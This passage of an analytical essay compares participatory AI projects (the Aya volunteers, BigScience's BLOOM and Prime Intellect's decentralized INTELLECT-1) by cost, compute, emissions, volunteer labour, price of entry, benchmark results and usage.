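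It is also unclear which principles caused the difference. In 2025 *C3AI* noted that researchers had not yet studied how far a model trained this way follows any particular principle. A participant whose proposal made the final list could not be sure that it had affected the model's answers.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* also objects that the principles most participants choose will govern everyone. A religious minority could have its proposal voted down and then have to use a model that follows the majority's rules. At BigScience, three speakers of a language could add it to the corpus without winning a vote. Participants in the Anthropic experiment had more influence over what the model would say, but only on questions the organizers asked them. The researchers decided who could take part and how to turn votes into principles.

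### Volunteers who wrote the answers

The Aya project let volunteers write the answers, which BLOOMZ's template writers had no chance to do. *Aya Model* (2024) reports that 2,997 people from 110 countries took part over a year. Native speakers wrote 204,000 pairs of requests and answers in 65 languages. According to *Aya Dataset* (2024), volunteers wrote new examples or corrected existing ones between June and December 2023, and the project then checked samples for quality.

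Writing answers for a model to learn from is a more direct way to influence an assistant's values. For example, someone who is asked in Yoruba how to treat an elderly relative could write the advice a Yoruba speaker would expect, rather than a translation of American advice.

The volunteers' 204,000 handwritten pairs, however, equal only about 0.04% of the roughly 514 million examples in the wider Aya Collection. Most of the collection came from existing datasets that fluent speakers had fitted with templates or software had translated. Developers can give a small dataset a larger share of the training, so the volunteers' influence depended heavily on how much weight the developers gave their examples.

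The Aya model did better than BLOOMZ on most of the tasks its developers used to compare them, and it covered about twice as many languages. These results measure its abilities more than its values, and the two models also differed in their base models and much of their training data.

Volunteers' work could also fail to reach the model. Wolof speakers wrote examples for the Aya dataset, but the developers had to leave Wolof out of the Aya model's training. BLOOM's corpus did include Wolof.

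## What each form costs and who can afford to take part

BLOOM cost far more to make than INTELLECT-1, mostly because it was a much bigger model. Involving volunteers mainly added time and labour. Prime Intellect has not published its total processor-hours, spending or electricity use, so the table gives estimates based on the figures the company did publish. Nobody has published the volunteers' hours either.

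| | BLOOM | INTELLECT-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 18 months from the start of the project to release | About 7 weeks from launch to release |
| Training time | 118 days | 42 days |
| Processors | 384 A100s on one supercomputer | Up to 112 H100s from 30 providers |
| Processor-hours | 1.08 million (3.46 million with all experiments) | 41,000–65,000 (estimate) |
| Value of the computing | €3 million grant; $2–5 million at cloud prices | $100,000–160,000 (estimate) |
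| Paid staff | Two programme managers and 12–45 people working full-time | Nine named team members |
| Unpaid labour | 7,000–88,000 hours (estimate) | About 300 hours (estimate) |
| Electricity used by the processors | 433 MWh | 29–45 MWh (estimate) |

The calendar times are not quite comparable. Prime Intellect announced its plans in April 2024, six months before its training run began, and used existing text datasets. BigScience spent 14 months preparing, partly because it was building its own corpus.

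### What BLOOM's computing was worth

The French state supplied BigScience's computing at no charge. According to BigScience's *Short history*, the founders applied for 5 million processor-hours in February 2021. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers open-source neural network with 176B parameters* (2022) quotes BigScience's estimate that the grant was worth €3 million. GENCI described the training as equivalent to 5 million hours of computation, but that figure probably refers to the whole allocation, since it is nearly five times what the final run used.

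BigScience (2022) estimated the training cost in BLOOM's model card at $2–5 million in cloud computing, including preliminary experiments. The card listed $7–15 million until teven proposed the lower figure in *Training cost estimate*.

*Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) attributes 24.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide to the electricity the processors used in BLOOM's final training run. The total rises to 50.5 tonnes when it includes manufacturing the equipment and the power the cluster draws even when idle. The final run accounted for 37% of the electricity the processors used during the workshop. A trial model with 104 billion weights used more than half as much electricity as BLOOM.

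### Checking the processor-hours

The rule of thumb C = 6ND gives the number of calculations in each run:

BLOOM: 6 × 176.2 billion × 366 billion ≈ 3.87 × 10²³

INTELLECT-1: 6 × 10 billion × 1 trillion = 6 × 10²²

BLOOM therefore needed about six and a half times as much computation. Dividing by the speed of the processors converts this into hours. BigScience's model card gives a speed of about 150 trillion calculations a second for each A100, so BLOOM should have taken

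3.87 × 10²³ / (1.5 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 717,000 processor-hours.

The reported figure is 1,082,990 hours, 51% more than the estimate. A likely reason is that software for training very large models often saves memory by repeating some calculations instead of storing the results. These repeated calculations add about a third to the work, and the measured speed includes them but the rule of thumb does not. Including them raises the estimate to 956,000 hours. Breakdowns could explain some of the rest, since one or two processors failed each week and software faults stopped the run for hours at a time.

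For INTELLECT-1, Jaghouar and colleagues report that the processors achieved between 36% and 41% of their theoretical speed, which for an H100 is about 990 trillion calculations a second. At the lower rate, the run needed

6 × 10²² / (0.36 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 47,000 processor-hours,

and at the higher rate about 41,000. If all 112 processors had been present for 42 days, they would have supplied 113,000.

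The step count helps explain the difference. The last fifth of training began at step 74,700, so the whole run had about 93,000 steps. At 38 minutes per hundred steps, the steps took roughly 590 hours, or 25 of the 42 days. The nodes spent the remaining time exchanging results, waiting while newcomers downloaded the model, and recovering from interruptions. Once, four of 12 nodes dropped out together, and the team had to restart from a saved copy of the model.

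Doing all the calculations in 590 hours would take an average of about eight nodes, which is plausible for a run that grew from four nodes to 14. If eight nodes were connected for the full 42 days, their owners committed about 65,000 processor-hours.

Tom's Guide reported that members of the public could rent processors for the run at about $20 an hour. If that price was for a node of eight H100s, each processor cost about $2.50 an hour, and the run's computing was worth between $100,000 and $160,000.

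### Electricity and emissions

*LLaMA* (2023), Meta's paper on the models of that name, uses a simple formula for electricity:

energy = processor-hours × power per processor × data-centre overhead.

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. At that power, INTELLECT-1 would have used 29 to 45 MWh, excluding overhead. Luccioni and colleagues' figure for BLOOM, which also excludes overhead, is 433 MWh. BLOOM used more electricity per calculation because its processors were a generation older.

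Emissions also depend on the source of the electricity. The French grid, which is mostly nuclear, emitted 57 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, compared with the American average of 385 grams used in *LLaMA*. If INTELLECT-1's nodes had all run on average American electricity, they would have emitted 11 to 17 tonnes, about half of BLOOM's 24.7 tonnes, from around a tenth of the electricity. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) put BLOOM's footprint much higher, at 220 tonnes, because its general method assumed a different location and electricity supply.

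### How much work BigScience took

Akiki and colleagues traced contributions from 365 people. Suppose each of them gave only 20 hours, enough for a few meetings and an event or two. The total would be

365 × 20 = 7,300 hours.

If each gave four hours a week for the 60 weeks between the launch event and BLOOM's release, it would be

365 × 60 × 4 = 87,600 hours.

These totals equal about 4 and 52 years of full-time work. At $30 an hour, the labour was worth between $200,000 and $2.6 million, so the upper estimate is comparable to the value of the computing.

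In volunteer projects, a small core of people usually does much of the work, so the true figure is probably nearer the lower end. If a tenth of the 365 gave a day a week and the rest gave 20 hours each, the total would be about 24,000 hours. The 365 also include some Hugging Face employees and leave out people whose advice wasn't recorded.

Hugging Face's paid staff probably worked at least as many hours as the volunteers. Even 12 full-time workers, the lowest figure Linåker and colleagues gave, would have worked about 24,000 hours over the same 14 months, which equals the middle estimate for all the volunteers combined. A project that wants volunteers therefore also needs a sizeable payroll. Akiki and colleagues strongly recommend that future projects put significant resources into programme managers early on. Planning was hard at BigScience because nobody knew at first how many people would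 join or what they could do.

Prime Intellect had much less to coordinate. Its *INTELLECT-1 Release* thanks nine team members by name, along with a few outside specialists in data, research and instruction tuning. The 30 hardware providers had to set up their machines and keep them running. If this took each provider ten hours, the total would be 300 hours.

### The price of entry

BigScience's participants gave their time, and hardware contributors give money or equipment. The table converts both to dollars, valuing time at $30 an hour and assuming rental prices of $4 an hour for a B200 processor and 40 cents an hour for a consumer graphics card.

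| Way of taking part | Commitment | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|
| A BigScience event for cataloguing sources | 1–6 hours | $30–180 of unpaid time |
| Regular work in a BigScience group | 4 hours a week for 60 weeks | $7,200 of unpaid time |
| INTELLECT-1 | Eight H100s for 42 days | $20,000 in rent |
| Covenant-72B | Eight B200s for 42 days | $32,000 in rent |
| Pluralis-8B | One consumer graphics card for 40 days | $380 in rent |

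People could join the hardware runs with less time and money. Anyone who already owned a suitable graphics card paid only for the electricity to run it.

The $7,200 figure for unpaid time is also misleading, because most people could not have taken part in BigScience. Participants needed relevant expertise and, in practice, English, which excluded most speakers of the smaller languages in BLOOM, including many who knew those languages best. A Yoruba-speaking radio journalist with two jobs and little English could have judged Yoruba text well but would have struggled to take part. A university researcher whose employer counted the work as research might have contributed no unpaid time.

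Many people cannot afford to rent an H100 node. One hour costs more than many people earn in a day, and renting a node for the whole of INTELLECT-1 would have cost someone earning $30 an hour about four months' pay. But contributors do not need a degree or fluent English, and they can use a pseudonym. Pluralis-8B lowered the price enough for hobbyists with a gaming computer to take part, although $380 is still a lot of money in much of the world.

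BigScience could have removed part of the barrier to taking part by paying people, but it had no legal entity to pay them through. Paying three speakers of each of BLOOM's 46 languages $30 an hour for 100 hours would have cost $414,000, or 8% to 21% of the value of the computing. The money would have helped people who could not afford to volunteer, but they would still have needed interpreters or meetings in their own languages.

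### How BLOOM compared with GPT-3 and OPT

BLOOM was a respectable model for 2022, but not the best. The most comparable models were OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's OPT, which each had 175 billion weights and were trained mainly on English. On HELM, a collection of English tests from Stanford University, BLOOM was about as accurate as the original GPT-3 but scored below OPT and a later version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions.

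BigScience's own tests were slightly more favourable. On a set of English reasoning tasks, BLOOM was generally behind OPT when given no examples but matched or beat it when given one. It summarized text better than OPT in several languages. In programming, it solved 15.5% of problems at the first attempt, almost the same as GPT-NeoX, an open model with about a ninth as many weights. OpenAI's specialized Codex solved 28.8%.

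BLOOM's translations show what the volunteers' languages gained. BigScience scored them from 0 to 100 and compared them with those of M2M-100, a model built for translation. BLOOM scored higher from Swahili into English (37.4 against 30.4) but lower from English into Swahili (20.5 against 26.9). From English into Yoruba, BLOOM scored 2.6, which is close to useless, even though Yoruba was on its list of languages. M2M-100 scored 2.2, so Yoruba was hard for both models.

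### How INTELLECT-1 compared with similar models

Jaghouar and colleagues compared INTELLECT-1 with open models that companies had trained in single data centres. MMLU consists of four-choice exam questions on many subjects, and in HellaSwag a model picks the sensible continuation of an everyday scene.

| Model | Weights | Tokens | Calculations (× 10²²) | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
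| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 | 37.5% | 72.3% |
| LLaMA-7B | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 4.2 | 35.1% | 78.2% |
| Falcon-7B | 7 billion | 1.5 trillion | 6.3 | 26.2% | 78.2% |
| LLaMA-13B | 13 billion | 1 trillion | 7.8 | 46.9% | 81.1% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 | 45.3% | 78.6% |

INTELLECT-1 beat LLaMA-7B on exam questions, though it took 43% more computation to train, and it scored lowest of the five models on questions about everyday scenes. It was trained heavily on educational web pages, which may explain both scores. After instruction tuning, it solved 38.6% of the school mathematics problems in one test, slightly more than the tuned version of LLaMA2-13B (37.2%).

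The other models in the table all date from 2023, so INTELLECT-1 was already behind when it came out in late 2024. Jaghouar and colleagues acknowledge that the best models by then had been trained on ten times as much text.

### What participation cost in capability

Factors besides participation held BLOOM back. It had only about two tokens of training text per weight, compared with 100 for INTELLECT-1. The founders had settled on a very large model before any volunteers joined, and the research favouring smaller models appeared while BLOOM was already training. In response, BigScience trained BLOOM on another 25 billion tokens, but it had run out of new text and had to repeat some it had already used.

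BLOOM was also trained on many languages at once, and English made up only 30% of its corpus. This probably lowered its English scores, as multilingual training had in the design group's small trials. But the largest other languages were Chinese, French and Spanish, which together made up 40% of the corpus and were almost certainly on the organizers' initial list. The African languages accounted for only about 110 million of BLOOM's 366 billion tokens, and Basque for about 550 million. Leaving out Basque and the African languages would have made no noticeable difference to BLOOM's English.

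The third handicap was that BLOOM itself had no instruction tuning, while the later GPT-3 did. BigScience corrected this with BLOOMZ.

Concern for the smaller languages may have helped, since it pushed the design group towards a smaller model and more text. But participation took time, and in a fast-moving field a model released a few months late can look worse than it would have on time. Nobody can say how much sooner a small team would have finished, because BigScience also had to wait for its slot on Jean Zay.

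INTELLECT-1 was handicapped by slow connections between its nodes, which exchanged data at 0.5 to 4 gigabits a second, compared with up to 3,200 inside a data centre. The nodes still spent 83% to 96% of their time computing, depending on how far apart they were, because they trained separately between exchanges. But separate training can make each calculation less useful. Nobody can measure this loss directly for INTELLECT-1 because, as a commenter on the forum post *INTELLECT-1 Release* pointed out, Prime Intellect had not trained a comparison model in one place. In the company's earlier test with a model of 1.1 billion weights, training on four separate nodes took 20% more computation to reach the same quality.

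If INTELLECT-1 paid the same penalty, it needed between

1.2 / 0.96 = 1.25 and 1.2 / 0.83 ≈ 1.45

times as much processor time as a single data centre would have. The extra 25–45% was worth roughly $20,000 to $50,000, which is small beside the cost of assembling 14 nodes in one place for a team that doesn't own a data centre. A company that spread training over its own distant sites would have paid much the same penalty, so the distance between the machines caused it, whoever owned them.

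### Where the two models stand in 2026

Neither BLOOM nor INTELLECT-1 is competitive with the open models of 2026. ResterChed's *Kimi K3 Model Overview* lists one of these, Kimi K3, at 2.8 trillion weights, about 16 times as many as BLOOM and 280 times as many as INTELLECT-1. The number of weights is only a rough guide to ability, but the gap in computation is even larger. Clark's *Import AI 439* (2026) reports that Epoch AI measured the thousandfold gap between decentralized and commercial runs against Grok 4, a leading commercial model from 2025. By that estimate, BLOOM used about 1/1,500 as much computation as Grok 4, and INTELLECT-1 about 1/10,000.

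At recent growth rates, the thousandfold gap between decentralized runs and the largest commercial ones would shrink about fourfold a year and close in about five years (4⁵ ≈ 1,000). Epoch AI considers decentralized training on that scale technically feasible but doubts that developers will gather enough hardware so soon. BigScience instead relied on a public supercomputer. To match Grok 4, a government would now have to give a similar workshop more than a thousand times as much computation as BigScience received.

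### How many people use the models

A model can spread its makers' values only if people use it, directly or through something built on it. Hugging Face recently listed 11,914 downloads in a month for BLOOM and 1,023 for Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-1-Instruct*. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one copy can serve thousands of people and automated tests can download a model repeatedly. Even so, these numbers are low for models meant to open up AI to a wider public.

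BLOOM attracted more interest when it was new. Luccioni and colleagues monitored a hosted version that received 230,768 requests in about 18 days, or nearly 13,000 a day. It ran on 16 A100s, and about three quarters of the electricity was used to keep the model loaded, whether or not anyone was using it. A little-used model of this size is therefore expensive to keep available.

Most people also can't run BLOOM privately. Its weights take up 329 gigabytes, so just loading them requires at least five 80-gigabyte processors. BigScience released smaller versions, down to 560 million weights, that run on ordinary computers but are less capable. INTELLECT-1 is much easier to run because its weights fit on a single high-end graphics card.

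Low use matters less if a model serves a community that has nothing better. A few hundred Yoruba speakers could benefit from a good Yoruba model even if nobody else downloaded it, but BLOOM was trained on too little Yoruba text to be good at the language. In the languages it handled well, such as English, French and Spanish, people soon had better models. Developers have probably used BLOOM's licence more widely than the model, since they attached versions of it to tens of thousands of other models.
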